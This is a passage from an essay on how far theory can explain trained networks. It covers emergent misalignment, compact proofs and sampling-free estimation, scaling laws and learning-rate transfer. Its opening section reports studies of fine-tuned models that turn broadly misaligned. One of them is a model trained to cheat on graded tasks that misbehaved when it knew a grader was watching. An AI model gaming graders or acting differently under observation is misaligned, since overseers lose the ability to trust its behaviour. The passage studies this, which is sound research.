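The explanations came afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in GPT-4o that they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with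 Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with similar features in other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, explain why training would favour such a broad change. A model can learn to give bad answers in one domain only, but to get this result they had to add a penalty for changing its other answers. The broad solution fits the training examples better than the narrow one for the same size of weight change, and small disturbances to the weights damage it less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate during training. No run behaved meaningfully better on other questions while fitting the data equally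 well.

The arithmetic of the two-weight network shows how the general solution can be cheaper. Suppose that a question activates two features. One, with strength 3, stands for the kind of character who is answering and is active on every question. The other, with strength 1, is active only on questions about code. Fine-tuning has to raise the score of a bad answer by 1 on code questions. Starting from no change, gradient descent finds the smallest pair of weight changes that does this, which is 0.3 on the character feature and 0.1 on the code feature:

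- code questions: 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1
- all other questions: 3 × 0.3 = 0.9

The squares of these changes add up to 0.1. A solution that affects only code needs a change of 1 on the code feature, which makes the sum of squares 1, ten times as much. What the network learns therefore carries over almost fully to everything else.

Theorists knew long before 2025 that gradient descent favours small changes, so the principle was not invented to explain emergent misalignment. By Worrall's standard, that gives the explanation some support. But the strengths 3 and 1 are arbitrary here, and in a real model someone has to measure them. If we swap them, so that the code feature is the strong one, the smallest sufficient changes are 0.1 and 0.3, and the score on other questions rises by only 0.1. The same principle would then have explained equally well why the lesson did not spread.

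What a model learns in training does sometimes stay confined to similar situations. Astral Codex Ten describes work from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the model Claude on faulty, automatically graded tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, and it also misbehaved elsewhere if the prompt made clear that a grader was watching. Otherwise it was no worse than the ordinary model. If being graded is a strong feature of the input, the arithmetic fits this result too. An explanation that fits both outcomes has some value as an account of the mechanism, but neither Betley and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues could have used it to predict their results without first measuring the strengths.

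Nadaf came closer to doing so, in one model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found a few directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, removing the directions Nadaf found also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf also tested a rival explanation, that the misalignment is a side effect of many separate changes that also affect other topics. If so, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four topics should weaken the effect, but it made the effect stronger.

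Forecasting went less well. The first step of training predicted how far a model would later shift on each question, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because some questions are easier to shift than others whatever the training data. It did not predict what the models would write. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as being for a security course. In the original finding, the models trained on insecure code without that explanation gave misaligned answers more often.

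The effect also depends on details that no account of personas mentions, such as the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

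Measuring directions inside a pretrained model helps interpret it, but deriving emergent misalignment would require calculating from the pretraining text how strongly the model will connect one kind of bad answer with others. So far researchers have shown only that the pretraining data matters, and only in an artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained models on synthetic tasks with varying amounts of "misaligned" data, then fine-tuned them to misbehave on a single task. For a hard task, the ratio of the spread to other domains to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned data in pretraining grew. Repeating this with natural language would mean training many large models from scratch, which the paper describes as too expensive at the scale needed for reliable statistics.

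## Can behaviour be proved from the weights without interpreting them?

The seed and the hardware can change what a network learns, but after training the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary function. Running it on every possible input then proves, in a trivial sense, how it behaves. A network that has to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. The same check on a language model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ runs for prompts of only four tokens. A useful proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some regularity in the weights.

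### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each with a different seed. On average the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right. The researchers then devised 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any network of this type, the true accuracy is at least the computed minimum. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

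They began by interpreting one of the networks. Its attention layer gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so for the input 9, 12, 10, 11, the 12 gets about 71% of the attention and the 11 about 21%. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof can skip most inputs. Take the input 7, 31, 50, 20 and one wrong answer, say 31. Each of the four numbers contributes a quantity f, which is its attention before normalisation times the amount by which it favours 31 over 50. (The last number also affects the output directly, and we can include that in every f.) The network prefers 50 to 31 if f(7) + f(31) + f(50) + f(20) is negative. This total is the average of two others:

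f(7) + f(7) + f(50) + f(20) and f(31) + f(31) + f(50) + f(20)

If the network is right about 7, 7, 50, 20 and about 31, 31, 50, 20, both totals are negative, and so is their average. The network must then also be right about the input that mixes 7 and 31, so there is no need to run it on that input. Position has a slight effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

A verifier therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Their number grows as the cube of the vocabulary size, and 64³ is about 262,000. The proof also computes the network's main matrices once and reuses them, so the number of operations falls from about 141 trillion to about 34 million. The guaranteed accuracy falls much less, to 95.3% on average.

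### What shorter proofs need

The other 100 strategies avoid looping over three numbers at a time. The best of them needs about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2%. Some of the others guarantee, on average, fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs.

These proofs lose accuracy because they bound parts of the network separately. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number in the input. For one value of that number the parts are 0 and 10, and for another they are 10 and 0. The margin is always 10, but the lowest value of each part is 0, so adding the two minimums guarantees only 0. If we know that the second part depends on hardly anything except the largest number, we can add its average for each value of that number to the first part before taking the minimum, which raises the guarantee to 10. Without this step,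 the best short strategy guarantees 34.9% instead of 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers someone would still have to read off the network after granting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Running every input leaves about a billion of these numbers, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the shorter proofs 4,000 to 8,000. The proofs also produced some understanding. For example, replacing every row of one matrix with the average row hardly changed the guarantee, so the direct effect of the last input number must be nearly the same whatever that number is. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about the copying matrix, and they suspect this is because they did not fully understand how the network does the copying. They admit that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively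 new insight.

A proof can also be used to test an interpretation. The proof has to assume the worst possible value for anything the interpretation leaves out, so an interpretation that misses something important leads to a weak guarantee. Many of the short proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as if it had a single direction, from small numbers to large. This is a very good approximation in the 151 networks, where the main direction is about 620 times stronger than the next. The same proof strategy tended to give a higher guarantee where the approximation was better, although the closeness of the approximation explained only 41% of the variation in the clearest case. Researchers who disagree about how a network combines the members of a group, for example, could turn each interpretation into a proof and compare the guarantees for the same amount of computation. This would be a stricter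 test than comparing how well each interpretation fits a sample of activations.

### Errors that add up

A serious weakness of this approach is that small errors accumulate. The matrix of attention scores, for example, is a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

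A hundred errors of size 0.01 add up to 1 in the worst case, when they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 when their signs are random. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors cancel to that extent, and there may be no short argument for this. Gross and colleagues speculate that the lack of a short argument is common in neural networks. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid the problem, but the short proof was meant to save that work.

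They suggest estimating the typical case instead of seeking guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach.

### Estimates without samples

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so sampling works well enough for common behaviour but is impractical for rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

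ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its "matching sampling principle", every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to work from the network's structure and can't assume that the inputs it checks are representative of the rest. An explanation could just state the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

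Some facts are true by chance and have no explanation. Suppose only ten of a circuit's input bits affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that the other bits are irrelevant, but the algorithm still has to try the combinations to correct its estimate from 50% to 49%.

The principle has the most support for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The first step, finding one neuron's average output, is easy. If a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs, its weighted sum is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which we can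 calculate without sampling any inputs.

In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, and neurons with the same inputs tend to be active together. The algorithm therefore passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary contains each neuron's mean activation and the covariance of each pair, and more accurate versions add similar quantities for groups of three or four. These quantities are called cumulants. In a wide network each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so the higher cumulants are small and dropping them adds little error. If n is the width and the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ.

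Measurements on networks of various widths matched that rate closely when n was large. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same number of operations, in terms of squared error. With four layers the factor was 10 to 100. The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error under 30%, although sampling would usually have seen no such event at all. (The operation counts flatter the method somewhat. ARC has not optimised its code, which often takes longer to run than sampling.)

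The method works less well on deeper networks, and at eight layers the fourth-order version was already worse than sampling. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates, and the networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best entries mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes how some teams combined sampling with calculation from the weights. One team calculated which neurons would almost always be off or almost always on, and used its samples on the rest. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give calculation from the weights a better chance.

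### Trained networks

Training makes the problem harder because it can create the relations that the summary leaves out. For example, if two bits are random and a third is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, then any two of the three are independent, so their covariances are all zero. A calculation using only means and covariances would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1, but the true probability is zero. Random weights rarely produce a strong relation of this kind, whereas training will produce one if it lowers the loss. Keeping third-order cumulants would solve this example, but a similar rule about ten bits would need the tenth order, and the amount of computation rises steeply with each order.

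ARC has tried to explain some very small trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. For a sequence of two, this is the position of the smaller number, and ten weights are enough. ARC built a perfect version by hand with every weight equal to 1 or −1. If the input is 3 and then 5, its two memory neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second they hold

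ReLU(5 − 3 + 0) = 2 and ReLU(−5 + 3 − 0) = 0

The score for the first position is 2 − 0 = 2 and the score for the second is 0 − 2 = −2, so the network correctly chooses the first. In general, the first position's score is the second number minus the first, and the second position's score is the first number minus the second.

When the two numbers are close, the trained version compares them using two coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. A geometrical calculation gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

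ARC also has a test for whether such an explanation is complete. It counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that had to be true, with a yes-or-no fact counting as one bit. The explanation of the ten-weight network used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 11 for each of the two near-coincidences of one part in 2,048, making 40 in all. If this total is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the weights, nothing surprising remains, and ARC thinks this is plausible.

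Such an explanation handles the network's linear pieces one at a time, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. For a network of 32 weights that handles sequences of length three, ARC had to exploit approximate symmetries to keep the number of pieces down. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believes it more or less understands the network.

The researchers could not calculate the accuracy of a 432-weight network that handles sequences of ten. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving one number out. From this idea they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to the handmade ones or control the errors in their approximations. Interpretability research often produces this kind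 of understanding, but it was not enough for this calculation. ARC would regard merely matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

### The cost of explaining

Interpretability researchers usually begin by looking for a circuit, the smallest part of a network that produces its behaviour on some task. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. A search that doesn't try them all may miss the smallest set that works. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Adolfi and colleagues that interpretation becomes computationally prohibitive in larger models. They also cite a result from the same year by Méloux and colleagues that circuits and algorithms do not match one to one, so finding a circuit is not enough to identify the algorithm it runs. Sun and Toneva warn that for a task as broad as predicting the next word,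 the search may return the entire network.

Their test for whether two networks share an algorithm is partly a way to reduce this work. If a small model can be shown to work like a large one, interpreters need only study the small one, though they still have to interpret it. They checked the test on transformers they had programmed by hand to recognise whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. The average score was 0.43 between sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

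It is also unclear what would count as success. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define a good interpretation as the solution of a constrained problem:

minimise the length of the explanation subject to a minimum level of faithfulness

Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they require more than matching outputs. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a tolerance the user sets, and the parts must combine to give the behaviour of the whole.

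How short an explanation can be depends on how much error we allow. "It outputs the largest number" correctly describes the largest-of-four networks on 99.92% of inputs. Making that description exact means listing about 13,400 exceptions. At 24 bits for each input and 6 for the network's answer, a plain list takes about 400,000 bits, more than the roughly 270,000 needed to write out all 8,320 weights at 32 bits each. The short description is excellent if 99.9% accuracy is enough, but it saves almost nothing for someone who needs the exact behaviour. For safety, the exceptions may be what matters, so a short explanation that is accurate on average could be the wrong one to want.

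The length of an explanation is harder to define than its faithfulness because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues replace length with a measure of the model's own structure that a computer can minimise. They prove that a simpler decomposition gives a shorter explanation, but only under an assumption about how the two are related.

### Derivation as a source of structure

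A short proof has to use structure in the network, which Gross and colleagues found by interpreting it. A mathematical derivation could sometimes supply that structure instead. For example, a verifier could check whether each neuron in a modular-addition network uses a single frequency, as the theorem of Morwani and colleagues implies, and then use this to cover many inputs at once. If the pattern holds only approximately, the leftover errors will add up, as they did for Gross and colleagues.

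ARC proposes another way to use training. In one version of its principle, a second algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation as the weights change, taking about as long as the training itself. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares this to a proof by induction, in which the random network is the starting case and each training step has to update the explanation. ARC has reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained.

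A method of this kind would have to follow the whole training run and use the finished weights, so it would not let us derive a network's behaviour without training it. It would also not be an interpretation in the usual sense, because ARC expects that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans.

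## Can derivations of this kind reach large language models?

The trained networks that ARC more or less understands have a few dozen weights at most, while large language models have billions. Two lines of theoretical work apply to models of that size. Several theorists have tried to calculate how fast a model's loss falls as its makers add data and weights. Others derived a rule that lets engineers find a good learning rate for a large model by testing a small one.

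### How the loss falls with scale

The average loss of a language model on a test text falls along a smooth curve as its makers scale it up. Simon and colleagues report that, within a family of architectures, it follows a power law in the amount of data, the number of weights and the amount of computation. If only the data is in short supply and N is the number of training tokens, the law is

loss = L₀ + c/N^α

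L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The coefficient c sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Halving the part of the loss above L₀ takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is 8 times if α is 1/3 and about 42 times if α is 0.185.

AI companies need no theory to fit such a curve to small models and use it to decide how much data and hardware to devote to a large one. A derivation would have to produce the exponent from the training text, the architecture and the learning rule.

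### Interference between features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a scaling exponent for model width from superposition. It uses a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, in which some features are more common than others.

Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores only the m most common features. Its error is the total frequency of the features it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, this total shrinks roughly as 1/m^0.5. Other frequency distributions give other exponents, and some give no power law.

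The result changes if the layer stores every feature, in overlapping directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared overlaps between a vector of length 1 and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Two features in random directions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss comes from these squared overlaps, so it falls in proportion to 1/m. Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random gains little when there are far more features than dimensions. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have a squared overlap of at least 0.00098, while random directions average 0.001.

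The exponent is then close to 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies. It rises only if the frequencies fall off very steeply, and Liu and colleagues found the threshold by experiment, not by solving the model.

Liu and colleagues compared the prediction with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap between the models' output vectors for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. The models were not designed to fit the theory, and the theory has no adjustable exponent. But an earlier argument, which they cite, also gives 1/m for models that grow while their data stays fixed, so the test does not rule out every other explanation. Wider models also tend to be deeper, so the fit cannot separate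 the effect of width from that of depth.

### How far back a model can look

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of the text to calculate the exponent for data. They propose that a model trained on more data can use words further back.

The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as 1/n^β. An estimate of it from P tokens of text has a random error of about 1/√P, so the correlation is detectable only where 1/n^β is larger than 1/√P. Beyond the distance

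n* = P^(1/(2β))

earlier words look like noise. The other property is how much uncertainty about the next token remains for someone who knows the previous n. This uncertainty approaches its minimum as 1/n^γ. If the model makes good use of everything within the distance n*, the part of its loss above the minimum is proportional to 1/n*^γ, which equals

1/P^(γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much data lets a model use a context 3.7 times as long and removes about 35% of the loss above the minimum. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141.

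Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, and the loss fell at rates consistent with both numbers. They also made a more demanding prediction, that the loss after 5 words of context and the loss after 50 should follow the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend only on β and γ. The rescaled curves coincided, but mostly did not when the researchers used other values of β or γ. For one model, however, the curves matched best with a smaller β than the text gives.

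Counting words in the text gives β but not γ, because a particular run of twenty words almost never occurs twice. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained networks, so one of the two numbers in the prediction comes from the same kind of network whose learning it predicts. But they got consistent values of γ from language models that are not transformers, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

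The experiments were also small. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their theory applies at that scale.

### Does the exponent depend on the text?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that a language model's loss has three parts, which fall as 1/τ^(1/3), 1/m and 1/ℓ. Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the model's width and ℓ is its number of layers. In their account, the training text and the details of the architecture affect the coefficients of these parts but not the exponents.

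This leads to another constrained problem. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ weights, so for a fixed number of weights N the best shape is the solution of

minimise c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ subject to 12m²ℓ = N

The solution keeps width and depth in a fixed proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3), and this part of the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3). For Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, and the real models cluster near that ratio. This agreement is weak evidence, since Liu and Gore fitted the coefficients to the same models, and they calculate that any ratio from 20 to 180 would raise the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part.

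Liu and Gore's account gives an exponent of 1/3 for data, roughly twice what Cagnetta and colleagues calculate. Chinchilla's makers reported 0.28 and a later refit of their results gave 0.37, which favours Liu and Gore for larger models. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many words and the exponent depends on the text. Later, its predictions become sharper and the exponent settles at 1/3. Training for long enough on two texts with very different statistics could test this. TinyStories and WikiText are too alike for this test, as the difference between their predicted exponents is only about one and a half times its margin of error.

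Other work gives reasons to doubt that a single set of exponents is enough. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that an exponent can depend on data preparation and on whether the network's internal features change during training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture, and that rigorous theory does not yet cover transformers or attention. The exact results concern much simpler models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model that predicts each token from the one before it, using fixed random vectors for the tokens. Its formulas closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

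Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents in advance as a decisive test of any theory of scaling. They acknowledge that no framework can yet do this reliably across realistic settings, although they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. They also say the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions, but Liu and Gore think they are.

### Choosing a learning rate for a large model

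A training run fails if the learning rate is too high and makes too little progress if it is too low. Training a very large model many times to find the right rate is too expensive, and a short calculation shows why the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

Suppose a neuron has C inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights have random signs, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum is about √C times the size of a weight. Designers therefore make the starting weights about 1/√C in size, which keeps the sum near 1. The changes made by a training step add up instead of cancelling, because the sign of each weight's change depends on the sign of its input. The optimiser Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, so one step changes the sum by about ηC. With η = 0.0001, that is 0.1 for 1,000 inputs, but for 10,000 inputs it is 1, as large as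 the sum itself. To keep the effect of a step the same as C grows, engineers have to lower the learning rate in proportion to 1/C.

This rule is the core of maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021. They asked how the learning rate and starting weights can change with width so that training remains stable as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, only two kinds of useful training are possible in this limit. In one, the network's internal features stay at their random starting values. In the other, the features keep changing, and μP is the scaling that achieves this.

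*Tensor Programs V* (2022) applied the rule to transformers. With ordinary scaling, the best learning rate fell as the transformers got wider. Under μP, the best base rate, which the rule adjusts for width, stayed nearly the same. Engineers can therefore search for the best base rate on a narrow model. The number of weights grows as the square of the width, so a run at a tenth of the width takes about a hundredth of the compute for the same amount of text, and twenty such runs take about a fifth of the compute of one full-size run. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of μP and points to signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2.

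### Did engineers need the theory?

The theory specified how to scale the learning rate but did not prove that the best base rate would then stay the same as networks widened. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Yang and Hu observed that it did and conjectured why. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes the infinite-width limit and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

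Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review* (2026), which discusses the paper by Simon and colleagues, accepts μP as the field's one notable practical success. Chan adds that one can find such rules by experiment or with a simple toy model, and that deep learning engineers say academic theory has not helped them with language models. The engineers' claim is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of μP variants, unless many engineers found the rules for themselves. Chan is right that the heavy mathematics wasn't necessary, since the calculation with one neuron gives the main rule. But that calculation is still a derivation, because it uses the architecture and the learning rule and needs no measurement of a trained network.

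A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the change in a neuron's weights lines up with its inputs. Kosson and colleagues found that this held only briefly at the start of training in LLaMA-style language models. Each step uses a large batch of examples, so the change does not line up closely with any one input. For the rest of training, wide and narrow networks needed steps of the same size relative to their weights, whereas μP makes these relative steps smaller in wide networks.

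Weight decay corrects this. Late in training, the relative size of a step is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. If an engineer makes a network four times as wide and cuts η to a quarter, the relative steps halve, but they stay the same if the engineer also makes λ four times as large. Learning rates transferred well with the second recipe and poorly with the first, although only the first follows μP's rule throughout. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and that a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, achieves most of the same benefit. The derivation was right only about the first steps of training, so the good recipe it led to works partly for other reasons.

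### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see scaling laws and μP as early pieces of a proposed general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They also count as evidence for such a theory the small networks that theorists have solved completely, the edge of stability, and the success of calculations that treat networks as infinitely large. They compare these calculations with the gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules but which also describes a real parcel of gas. They suspect that finite networks are in general rough approximations to infinite ones, and say that finding a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not get in any other way would refute this.

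The last kind of evidence Simon and colleagues give is behaviour that recurs in very different networks. For example, two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produced nearly the same picture when they started from the same noise, even though one was a transformer and the other a convolutional network. Simon and colleagues want a theory of averages, but this result is about individual outputs. It suggests that for some tasks the data and the objective determine much more than an average, regardless of architecture.

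They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a third level, psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Each level should help the next. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and a theory of training might establish when this is true. Interpretability research in turn gives theorists phenomena to explain, such as the waves in addition networks.

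### Explaining what people already knew

Chan's main complaint is that theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters had already discovered. Neural collapse, the waves in addition networks and the circle of months were all discovered before they were explained. Theorists derived the fractal of belief states and the finer harmonics in language models' maps of the sky before anyone had looked for them, but only the harmonics concern large models.

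Chan also objects that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough, because it doesn't try to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned and so couldn't be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues agree about the scope. They expect a theory that reaches language models to take a long time, and in the meantime they hope for useful theories of separate parts, such as optimisers and learning rates. That answer is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular model will mislead its users, because that depends on the individual model rather than on averages. To understand emergent misalignment, researchers had to look inside the model and take measurements.

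Commenters had similar arguments under an essay called *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. One imagined physicists before the Second World War trying to find out whether the sun would destroy the earth. Their theories would have explained only fragments of what they saw until enough pieces were in place, and the commenter thinks that critics of deep learning theory are judging it at the same stage. The essayist replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which resemble the known relations between the mass and brightness of stars, but almost nothing that corresponds to the sun's composition or energy source. The essayist still wants more research on theory, and later became slightly more hopeful about some work on very wide networks.

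### The missing theory of data

A reader who commented on Chan's review concluded instead that the complexity missing from the theory must lie in the data, because theorists now understand a good deal about training but their results still explain little about the best language models. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to calculate that similarity in advance from the three tasks.

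The essay on deep learning theory describes an experiment from 2016 that supports this view. Theorists had hoped to explain generalisation by measuring how rich a set of functions an architecture can learn. If the set is small enough, the error on new examples cannot be much higher than on the training examples. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 training photographs with random labels. The networks learned every label without needing many more steps than usual. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

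A network trained on images randomly labelled with ten classes gets all its training images right and about 90% of new ones wrong. The same architecture and learning rule produce a good classifier when the labels are true. A bound on the gap between training error and test error that depends only on the architecture and learning rule has to hold in both cases, so it cannot be lower than about 90 percentage points. This is also a difficulty for Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to understand a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule, because the two networks share all three.

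Chan replied that the data can't be the whole explanation either, since a rock would learn nothing from any amount of it, and asked why a theory of data should be more useful than existing theories. Simon and colleagues think that both kinds of theory are necessary. The derivations that have come closest to language models support this view. The circle of months, the map of the sky and the exponent of Cagnetta and colleagues all start from measured statistics of text, as the commenter would expect. But the exponent also depends on the assumption that the network quickly learns to use all the words within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks.

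### Irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram doubts that there is much to find. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training picks out pieces of complicated computation that happen to fit together and do the job, rather than building an orderly mechanism, much as a builder might make a wall out of odd-shaped stones. Many simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. If the pieces that make up trained networks are also irreducible, there may be no shorter account of how the networks work.

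The argument cannot be true of every network, because five cosine waves reproduce most of what Nanda and colleagues' network does and describe it far more briefly than its weights do. Even when a system's details are irreducible, its averages can follow simple laws. Stein and Raidl's logistic map is hard to predict step by step, but for almost every starting value, its sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25 and has a long-run average of exactly ½. Mathematicians can prove both facts without running the map. Whether a language model's errors have such simple averages is an empirical question, and the scaling laws suggest that some do.

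### What 3.6 gigabytes rule out

An argument from counting is more precise. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could store. The answer was about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

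A long book contains about one megabyte of text, so writing this out would fill about 3,600 books.

If a model has memorised 28.8 billion random bits, a theory one book long could not predict everything that the model can recite. A one-megabyte book contains 8 million bits, so there are at most 2^(8 million) different books of that length, and they can describe at most that many different models. The memorised bits could have been any of 2^(28.8 billion) strings, so for nearly all of these strings, no book of that length describes the model correctly.

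Real text is not random, and a model uses part of its capacity for general patterns, which may well have a short description. But the conclusion holds even if only 1% of the capacity stores arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because those facts would still take up 36 megabytes.

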